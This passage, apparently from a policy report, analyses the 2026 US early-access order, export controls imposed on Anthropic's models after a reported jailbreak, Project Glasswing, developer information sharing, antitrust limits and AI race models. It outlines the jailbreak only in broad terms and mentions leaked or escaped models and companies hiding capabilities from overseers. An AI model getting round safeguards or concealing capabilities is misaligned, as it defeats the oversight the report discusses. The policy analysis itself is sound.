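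## The US early-access programme and the June 2026 export controls

While Congress argued over whether to override state laws, President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 inviting developers to give the government early access to powerful models so that it could examine them before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic then shut both models off for everyone.

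### Up to 30 days of access

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of models' hacking skills and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the benchmark to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer can also help choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early.

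A draft from May allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press. Before that draft, some officials had publicly compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", referring to the US agency that approves medicines. Both the draft and the final order rejected that idea.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order's 30-day period comes before a model is released to trusted partners. Many people took it to be a month of review before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have exclusive access, so the government and a few companies could in principle keep a model from the public indefinitely.

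The benchmark covers only hacking, the skill that had caused alarm about Mythos Preview in April. A model that unexpectedly became good at designing pathogens but was poor at hacking would not meet the order's test. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other possible gaps: major developers may decline to take part, officials may define covered models too narrowly, and the review may be too short to find the risks. The order also relies on existing budgets, though such testing needs specialists and a lot of computing power.

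### Two accounts of the June dispute

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in the second week of June. Fable 5 is a limited version of Claude Mythos 5, which the company had given to only a few organisations because of its hacking ability. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that a researcher at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about it.

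At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Because a company can't easily tell which customers are foreign nationals, Anthropic disabled the models for all customers to be sure of complying.

The administration blamed Anthropic for the export controls. One official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that another official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in its response to the vulnerabilities. Officials also feared that Chinese or Russian military intelligence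 services could use the models, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*. The institute, a think tank that supports the administration, expects the government to need such powers again.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter did not explain the danger. Officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, a user asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It added that nobody can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. A security researcher quoted by the R Street Institute, a free-market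 think tank, reviewed the findings and thought ordinary defenders would make such requests.

On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better technical argument. A jailbreak threatens national security only if it helps attackers do something they could not otherwise do, and nobody has published an example of this one doing so. The government may have had evidence it didn't share. Its complaint that Anthropic refused to pause the launch is harder to dismiss, because delaying a launch for a few days is much less disruptive than withdrawing a model that people already rely on. But outsiders don't know how long a pause officials wanted or what they told the company at the time.

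Early access did not prevent the dispute over Fable 5, because the dispute was about how much protection is enough for a model known to be dangerous, not about a newly discovered skill. The government already knew that the underlying model could hack, and it had helped Anthropic test the safeguards in the weeks before launch.

### The terms of Anthropic's return

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, citing "significant progress" in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). The permission covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it had gone offline.

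In exchange, according to DW, Anthropic committed to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a fragile truce.

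The company also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique Amazon reported in more than 99 percent of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The Free Press Journal reports Anthropic's statement that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If the testers did think that of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the department needed a worldwide shutdown rather than a quick repair.

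The commitment on future models may matter more than the classifier. Anthropic has promised to cooperate on models whose capabilities nobody knows yet, and the government has said what it may do if the company doesn't, so early access is no longer purely voluntary, at least for Anthropic.

### A request to OpenAI

On the day Commerce eased its controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had shown officials the model beforehand, and they had asked for a limited launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling this "bad news" because the company had planned to open the model to everyone. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

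Limiting GPT-5.6 to partners for two weeks did far less damage than withdrawing Fable 5, because few customers yet depended on the new model. Partners could also use the time to find and fix flaws. But neither OpenAI nor the government published the results that would have justified the delay or explained why it ended, so other developers could not tell from the case what level of capability or safeguards would be acceptable.

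### Was it an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several problems with using such a letter here.

The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users from listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But the letter barred nearly all foreign nationals, whatever their country or work, and did not explain what military use it was meant to prevent. The department also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That law better fits a model with new hacking skills, but it applies only to exports.

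When someone uses Fable 5 from Paris, they send a question to a server and receive an answer, while the model's weights stay on the server. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if it "releases" the technology. The department said in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology was not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

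The department could reply that users can extract a model's skills through distillation, which Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing. But the essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from the version a computer runs. That is also possible with enough effort, yet the deemed-export rule exempts that version.

Other lawyers give the government more credit. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Rozenshtein has also suggested that a model's individual answers might count as technology if they contain information needed to build something already subject to export controls. A detailed answer about a weapon might qualify, but the June letter restricted the models as a whole. The government's case is strongest for foreign employees with access to the model weights, since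 they can obtain the technology itself, and much weaker for ordinary customers.

The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the models' answers are informational materials that the government may not restrict. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question, which would leave developers facing the same uncertainty if it imposes controls again. Just Security adds that without broader safety rules for AI, the department may have only private letters of this kind to use.

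### Licensing in practice

The executive order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That disclaimer applies only to the interpretation of one section of the order and does not remove the Commerce Department's powers under export law. The June letter therefore did not strictly violate it, but it did require a licence, in the ordinary legal sense, for two named models.

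Critics on both left and right conclude that the government now in effect runs a licensing system. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government's steps together created one, though no single step did. Conner (2026) later asked in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, which models the framework covers, who can see it, and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. On the right, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more burdensome than anything under President Biden.

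The evidence for this comes from three models and two companies within one month. OpenAI was legally free to refuse the request it received, but the request came within two weeks of the shutdown at Anthropic, when refusing must have looked very risky. The critics are right in the sense that a developer with a model at this level would be unwise to launch it without asking.

In a proper licensing system, developers would at least know how to get a licence. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, complained that nobody knew the requirements, including the administration. Saif Khan, a former adviser to President Biden, called the system "almost vibes-based" in remarks quoted by PYMNTS, and blamed a failure to hire experts in advance.

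The lack of rules also makes it hard to tell a safety decision from a political one. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, which included an attempt to label the company a supply chain risk. Conner accepts that the June controls may have been legitimate and another administration might have imposed them. But an official who acts on a real danger can't easily prove the danger was real when the letter, the evidence and the standard are all secret.

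### Finding a new skill under secret rules

The agencies had completed the framework by 4 August, when White House staff went through it with selected companies. The administration decided not to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that can see it. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

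People briefed on the meetings described parts of the framework to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). It covers closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the government's review, the model must stay in a secure environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

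Suppose a company that wasn't invited is a few weeks from finishing a model when an engineer finds that it can break into the control systems of a power grid, which nobody trained it to do. The company can't run the classified benchmark and doesn't know what counts as state of the art. The order allows it to ask the government, but it hasn't seen the procedure or the accompanying promises of confidentiality. If the new skill were in biology, the company wouldn't know whether the framework covered it, because the order mentions only hacking while the leaked definition refers to national security in general.

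Even a company that has seen the framework can use a new model internally before the government gets access to it. In early 2026, the best models inside AI companies were about two months ahead of the best public ones, according to the America First Policy Institute. If staff use a model for 60 days before release and the government has access only for the last 30, staff will have had any new capability for a month before the government sees it. Submitting the model later lengthens that period. The June letter left a similar gap because it named two models, so foreign employees remained free to use any stronger successor.

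Officials have good reason to prefer testing a nearly finished model, since results from an early checkpoint can be out of date by release. But they could ask for an immediate warning about a dangerous skill and still test the final version later. The institute proposes a similar rule, under which a company would have to disclose any model that matches or beats its previous best on the classified benchmark, whatever the model's stage of development. This would work well for hacking but would miss a surprising skill in another field unless the government built benchmarks for that field too, which the institute also recommends.

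It is not publicly known whether the 30-day review starts again if the developer improves the model on day 20 or discovers the grid attack on day 25. A company that expects a long delay has a reason to stop looking for new skills in the model once the review has begun.

The secrecy makes this worse, because a company that reports the grid attack can't predict whether officials will ask for a small repair, a few weeks of limited access or a complete shutdown. If it doesn't search for such capabilities, it has nothing to report. A regulator that depends on developers to find unforeseen capabilities should make reporting one safer than not looking, for example by promising a short review with a fixed deadline for any prompt report.

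The framework explicitly excludes models once a developer has released them openly, which also creates an odd incentive. A company could avoid the review by releasing a model openly, even though it can't recall downloaded weights as it could a closed model.

Tech Policy Press accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable in principle. Some secrecy in that review is justified, because a benchmark loses much of its value if developers can train on the questions, and publishing the exact cutoff score might tempt them to aim just below it. But the government could keep the questions and scores secret while publishing which kinds of skill it tests for, when a company must report, who decides, and how to challenge the decision.

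### Compulsory tests and government approval

In June 2026 an OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would press for mandatory evaluations, and in December Microsoft called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models. Large developers have commercial reasons to support this idea, since they can afford the tests and a rule that binds everyone stops rivals from gaining time by skipping them. Those reasons don't make the idea wrong, but lawmakers should take care that the tests don't shut out smaller companies whose models pose little danger.

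The most obvious gap in the executive order is that developers can decline to take part. Compulsory testing would close this gap, but it would probably need a new law, since the order does not require testing. Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens after a bad result. If the government can only report what it found, a company may release the model anyway. Letting the government block the release indefinitely would turn compulsory testing into licensing.

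Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* examines full approval regulation, in which a company must run a minimum set of experiments and the government grants or refuses a licence based at least partly on the results. The paper gives reasons to think that a simple copy of this system would suit frontier AI badly. Emergent capabilities add to the difficulty, because testers will probably miss some of them. If a model has five dangerous skills and testers have an independent 90 percent chance of finding each one, they will miss at least one about 41 percent of the time. Approval could then give the public more confidence than the tests justify.

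The legal obstacles are serious too. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the president could not lawfully impose general licensing without a statute and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. A statute could still conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether model weights are speech but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the Supreme Court has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open models.

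A narrower power looks more workable. Even while objecting to the June letter, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by law. Conner suggests that Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Under such a law, the Commerce Department would have had to explain its concern about Fable 5, and Anthropic could have challenged the evidence before a judge. The power could also cover skills not listed in advance, because it would depend on evidence of serious danger rather than on a model failing a particular test.

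Lawmakers could also regulate large developers rather than particular models, as Ball (2025) proposed with a co-author before joining the White House science office. A duty to report dangerous discoveries would then apply to everything the company trained, including models it never planned to release. It would not cover a small company that trained a model with unexpected capabilities, so lawmakers would also need a rule based on capabilities.

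### Leaving standards to developers

The James Madison Institute, another think tank, argues that the government doesn't need coercive powers. Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test models before release since 2024, and other developers have joined them. The institute prefers to build on this voluntary testing and on cooperation among the companies. It warns that officials with the power to hold back a model could demand political concessions.

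Developers are well placed to write technical standards, since they see new capabilities first and can replace a saturated test in weeks. The June dispute gives their case some support, because a technical fix ended it. But companies can rewrite or ignore voluntary standards, just as they can their own safety frameworks.

An essay in War on the Rocks draws a different lesson from June, arguing that without a proper institution, unverified claims from private companies end up determining what the government does. Amazon's report set off the shutdown, and the public relies mostly on Anthropic's account of how little the jailbreak could do. A standard agreed among such companies would not solve this unless an independent party could check their claims.

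Developers could therefore draft the tests and update them often, while a public body checks the results and adds its own secret tests. Congress would still have to decide who may stop a release, on what evidence and for how long.

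## Project Glasswing, information sharing among developers and antitrust law

Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos Preview model two months before the Commerce Department restricted two of the company's models. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking skill and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave it to organisations that could use it to repair important software. Giving vetted users a model first is called a staged release. No law required this one, and a group of companies did most of the work.

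Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including large technology companies such as Microsoft, Google and Apple, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software. Partners would share what they learned "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic would report publicly within 90 days. The company also suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such work.

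### More flaws than people could fix

In May, Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, including 400 of high or critical severity.

Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Its figures show how the numbers shrink once people have to do the work:

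| Stage | Flaws of high or critical severity |
|---|---|
| The model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real, and as severe as the model had estimated | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

About 69 percent of the real flaws were as serious as the model had estimated. In April, Anthropic's contractors had agreed exactly with 89 percent of the model's severity ratings in a smaller sample, so the April figure probably overstated the accuracy of its ratings.

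Maintainers had patched only 14 percent of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic notes that many reports were still recent and that it may have missed some repairs. It also concedes that it was adding to the work of already overloaded maintainers, some of whom asked it to slow down. The extra time from a staged release is useful only if somebody repairs the software before attackers get a similar model. Until the flaws are repaired, the list of them is also a target for theft.

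The security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme a "fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. Anthropic has good reason to withhold details of flaws that attackers could still use, but less reason to be the only one counting those flaws, since an outside auditor could check the totals without publishing anything dangerous.

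Epoch AI found a sharp rise in published vulnerabilities at 21 organisations, which is a partial check on Glasswing's results. Extra spending on the search may explain much of the rise, but that matters less for judging Glasswing than for judging the model, because Glasswing's plan included paying people to search harder.

### Who chose the partners

Anthropic chose the participating organisations, though the US government had some influence. In late April the company wanted to add about 70 more, which would have brought the total to around 120. The White House opposed this over security concerns, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Officials reportedly also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve so many users. The company replied that "compute is not a constraint", according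 to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

A month later, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. Many supply power, water, healthcare or communications. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people, and it required each to meet its security requirements before joining. These criteria are sensible, but outsiders can't tell how well Anthropic applied them because, as ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* noted, the company named neither the new partners nor their countries.

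European governments were among those left out at first. Euro-area finance ministers met to discuss how to respond to their lack of access, according to The Next Web. At the start of June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would be the first EU body to join.

CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* attributes the delay to Europe's own regulation, a lack of expertise and American distrust. Placing the model on the European market would have triggered the AI Act's duties, which gave a developer some reason not to release it there. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe’s AI safety apparatus* doubts that overregulation is the whole story and points out that Anthropic had signed the EU's Code of Practice. The Act also had not changed by June, when ENISA's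 access was on its way. White House resistance to a larger programme probably did at least as much to prolong the delay.

Smaller organisations had to wait longer. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will need such tools, but about 200 organisations had access after the June expansion. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a fund of $35 million in credits that Anthropic set up in August to help open-source maintainers. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme with three levels of access, which security teams can apply to join. An application process is fairer than a private list, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

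### A rival's discovery as a warning

Software makers learned about flaws in their products through Project Glasswing, but other AI developers need to know which capabilities a new model turned out to have and how its testers discovered them.

Leading developers build similar models by similar methods, so a skill that surprises one developer is likely to appear in the others' models. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded the trend in hacking skill in the same spring. A developer that hears of a rival's discovery can test its own unfinished model for that skill and prepare safeguards before its staff start using the model. Finding a skill once shows that a model at about that level can have it, even if another attempt to find it fails.

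Sharing test results also makes up for weak tests. Suppose five developers train models with the same hidden skill, and each has a 30 percent chance of noticing it on its own. If they share their results, the chance that at least one of them notices and warns the rest is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83 percent. The real gain would be smaller, since developers use many of the same tests and so tend to miss the same things.

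Competitors who receive a warning about a dangerous capability also learn that it is within reach, and a careless one might try to build it. The warning should therefore describe the danger and the test that revealed it, but leave out the training methods.

The main channel for such warnings is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share three kinds of information. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, and threats, such as a group trying to steal or manipulate a model. The third kind, "capabilities of concern", covers skills that could do large-scale harm, including hacking, acting autonomously and helping with biological weapons. An unforeseen dangerous skill would fall under this heading.

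Little is known about how members use the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 reports that members have successfully shared information covered by the agreement, and mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. It doesn't give an example of one company warning another about a model's new skill, or state how quickly members share information. It came out seven weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first obvious test of whether such a warning would arrive in time.

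The agreement is voluntary, and developers outside the Forum do not automatically hear what members learn. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. That should be a priority, because new developers with small safety teams have the most to gain from others' discoveries. In May, the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) added that a developer could brief a government agency on a novel capability, and called for clearer legal protection for sharing.

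### The Paris Call

Governments joined the effort on 9 November 2026, when French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text, published as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits policymakers, researchers and developers to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". The warnings would cover serious hacking incidents, losses of control over AI and other "precursor signals of serious harm". A newly discovered skill could count as such a signal before anyone has used it, which makes this wording better than California's definition of a critical safety incident.

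The commitment's detailed terms are weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing this information in good time, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They set no deadline for alerts and do not specify who should receive them, so a company could keep a dangerous discovery to itself for months without clearly breaching the commitment.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) first listed six countries and ten companies as signatories. It stayed open to new signatures, and the Dutch government's later list has nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part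 in the discussions. CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks the text is too weak to be effective.

Google and Meta already belong to the Forum, so their absence does not cut them off from other American developers. China's absence is a larger gap, because no Chinese developer belongs to the Forum or has signed the Call. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Google did sign ten broad principles in December, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia.

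### When prevention fails

Companies' safety policies deal mainly with prevention and give much less guidance on what developers should do together after a dangerous model leaks or escapes.

If thieves stole the weights of a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, several companies could help respond. The model's developer would know best what it can do, cloud companies might be able to spot someone running it, software makers would know which of their flaws are still open, and rival developers could lend their own models to speed up the repairs. If these companies had never agreed who calls whom, or who may share what, they would spend the first days working that out.

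The gap has an economic cause. Everyone benefits from a good joint response, but each company pays for its own preparations, so each has reason to do too little. People who plan for nuclear accidents and pandemics face the same problem and deal with it by making commitments in advance, agreeing on common procedures and keeping a permanent forum for coordination.

AI developers could start by exchanging plans that state which events would trigger a response, what the company would do, and who would decide. The plans also need to explain how the company would reach its decision, since an unexpected capability may not match any listed trigger. Developers could then rehearse the plans together to find where they conflict. They could do all of this without predicting which capability will cause problems.

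### What antitrust law allows

Competing companies have to be careful about what they agree on. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, reviews the American law on this. The main rule, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade".

A court first asks whether there was an agreement. Anthropic decided alone to hold back Mythos Preview, so its decision raised little difficulty on this point. If it had agreed with OpenAI that neither would sell a model with such skills, the agreement would have raised a much more serious antitrust question.

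If competitors did agree, the court looks at the kind of agreement. It normally treats fixing prices, dividing up customers or restricting output as illegal *per se*, meaning automatically, regardless of motive. Two developers that agreed to charge a minimum price so they could fund safety research would probably lose, even if they were sincere. The court judges most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

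Joint testing and warnings about dangers belong in this more lenient category, and Felstead expects courts to uphold most of them. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were public. Testing unreleased models would be more useful but somewhat riskier, because a competitor might learn about product plans or release dates. A warning that a model can break into power grids is easy to defend unless it also includes the model's launch date and price.

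Agreements to delay or withhold a model are much more dangerous, because they restrict output. Felstead considers four versions of a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers pause work when a model fails a test for dangerous skills:

| Arrangement | Likely treatment in a US court |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure | Little risk, since there is no agreement |
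| Developers sign a contract to pause if any of their models fails | Considerable risk of automatic illegality |
| Each developer signs with the same auditor and promises to pause if another's model fails | Risky, though an independent auditor and fixed tests would help the defence |
| A law requires the pause | No violation |

Courts have sometimes declined to apply the automatic rule, as in a case about college sports, where teams must agree on rules to have a game at all. Developers could argue that powerful AI likewise needs common safety rules, but the comparison looks weak because they can sell models without agreeing to pause.

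OpenAI's charter promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but assisting would presumably need the other company's consent, and doing both might amount to an illegal agreement.

### Possible remedies

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could publish guidance on collaboration between competitors. They withdrew their 2000 guidelines in December 2024, and Felstead wants new ones that explicitly protect safety research. Restoring the old text would do little for the largest developers, because its "safety zones" covered only companies with a combined market share of 20 percent or less, or research that at least three independent efforts could replace. A better precedent is the two agencies' 2014 statement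 on sharing cybersecurity information.

A group of developers can also ask the Justice Department now for a business review letter on a specific plan. The department may say that it doesn't intend to sue, say that it will, or decline to answer. A refusal to answer could leave the developers worse off than if they hadn't asked. Even a favourable letter describes only the department's present intentions. Neither a letter nor guidance stops a state or a private company from suing, and private parties bring most antitrust cases.

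Congress can offer firmer protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already guarantees the rule of reason for many joint research contracts. Companies that notify the government can also limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Joint tests would often qualify, but pauses probably would not, because the law excludes agreements that restrict marketing or distribution. Felstead suggests an exception for transparent, temporary and reviewable pauses that respond to something specific, such as an emergent capability.

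Another model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts exchanges of information about cyber threats from antitrust law. A draft bill from the Law Reform Institute would do the same for information and assistance about "frontier model risk". An exemption suits unforeseen skills best, because a developer that discovers one needs to warn others within days and can't wait for a letter. However, Congress should define the exemption narrowly, because "assistance" in reducing a risk could be read broadly to include an agreement not to release a product.

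It is easy to exaggerate how much antitrust law hinders information sharing. Felstead concedes that legitimate safety work may not break the law, but argues that uncertainty discourages companies. Anthropic did ask for guidance in 2024, but the Forum's members have shared information since 2025 under arrangements designed to comply with antitrust law. Their reluctance to reveal commercially valuable discoveries may be at least as big an obstacle, and an antitrust exemption would not remove it.

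### Protecting the public or the incumbents

Antitrust law also exists for good reasons. The largest companies could use safety cooperation as an excuse to protect themselves from competition. They could agree on tests that only they can afford, or label a small rival's product unsafe. A joint delay would especially help a company that was falling behind.

Early access can have a similar effect even when nobody intends it. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security services and received Mythos Preview at the start, while many smaller competitors did not. The partners also learned to work with a product that Anthropic planned to charge them for once the credits ran out.

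Some safeguards would be easy to adopt. Any serious developer should be able to join the exchange of warnings, including one too small to pay for membership. An independent body could hold the reports and remove prices, customers and launch dates before passing them on. It could also publish how many warnings it received and how long they took to reach everyone. Agreements to withhold a model need stricter treatment, because the companies deciding whether a danger justified the delay might also profit from it. A public authority should have to approve each agreement for a fixed period.

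## Proposals to slow development, by agreement or by law

Even if antitrust law let competitors agree to hold models back, each company would have a reason to break the agreement. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that too, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why companies that would all rather slow down keep going.

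### Why each company rushes

Suppose two companies are about to release new models, and each can either test its model fully or rush it out. The numbers in this table are invented and stand for what each company gains.

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 2, B gets 7 |
| A rushes | A gets 7, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B tests, A gets 7 by rushing and 5 by testing. If B rushes, A gets 3 by rushing and 2 by testing. So A does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both rush and get 3, although each would get 5 if both tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

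A penalty for rushing can make testing the better choice. The penalty must exceed 2 if the rival tests and 1 if the rival rushes, so a penalty above 2 is enough in either case. These thresholds apply to the penalty a company expects, so if the regulator catches only one rusher in four, the fine must exceed 8.

The table leaves out the public's losses and the chance that a rushed model ruins both companies. It also leaves out that there are more than two leading developers, that some are further ahead than others, and that they can watch each other and change course. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that the game changes with the probability of a catastrophe and with whether the losing company's model could cause one.

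With the same numbers, let q be the chance that a rushed model causes a catastrophe that leaves both companies with nothing, and assume the risks from the two models are independent. A company that rushes alone expects 7(1 − q), which is less than the 5 it would get by testing too once q is above 2/7, or about 29 percent. If both rush, each expects 3(1 − q)², while a company that tests against a rushing rival expects 2(1 − q), which is better once q is above 1/3. So both companies rush when q is below 29 percent, and both test when it is above 33 percent. Between those values, each does best by doing what the other does.

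Nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe, and it is especially hard to estimate when the danger comes from a skill that nobody has found yet. A company that puts it at 10 percent will rush, while a rival that puts it at 40 percent will test and lose most of the market. Honest disagreement about the risk from unforeseen skills could therefore keep a race going even if everyone involved dreaded a catastrophe.

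Fudenberg and Koh get a similar result from a model in which two companies advance over time. When the risk is high enough, each wants to stop only if the other stops, and both may race forever if news that a rival has stopped travels too slowly. In their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), companies can hide new capabilities until deployment. The longer a company can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before anyone responds, and the harder it is to sustain a slower pace. This is another reason for rules to cover models in internal use.

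### More companies, more speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks, and examines what happens as the number of companies grows. Each company divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" but slows the company down. The model assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that a catastrophe hurts every company, whoever causes it.

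If the industry's total resources are fixed, splitting them among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Companies can expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size, but in a larger market they race even though they expect achieving it to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would also hit a company that stayed out, so companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

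Giving each company more resources always speeds up the race. When the number of companies is below the critical size, extra resources can also make development safer because there is more to spend on safety, but above that size they make it more dangerous. Limiting access to computing power could therefore increase risk in a concentrated industry. The economists find that having fewer companies, binding commitments to caution or a cautious public project can each help in some circumstances.

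The model explains well why a company might fear a race and join it anyway. It is less useful for setting policy, because the critical size depends on things nobody can measure, such as how likely a catastrophe is. The companies in the model also choose only once, so none of them can change its plans after finding a dangerous skill partway through. Having fewer companies might reduce racing, but it would also leave fewer independent teams to notice a skill that the others had missed.

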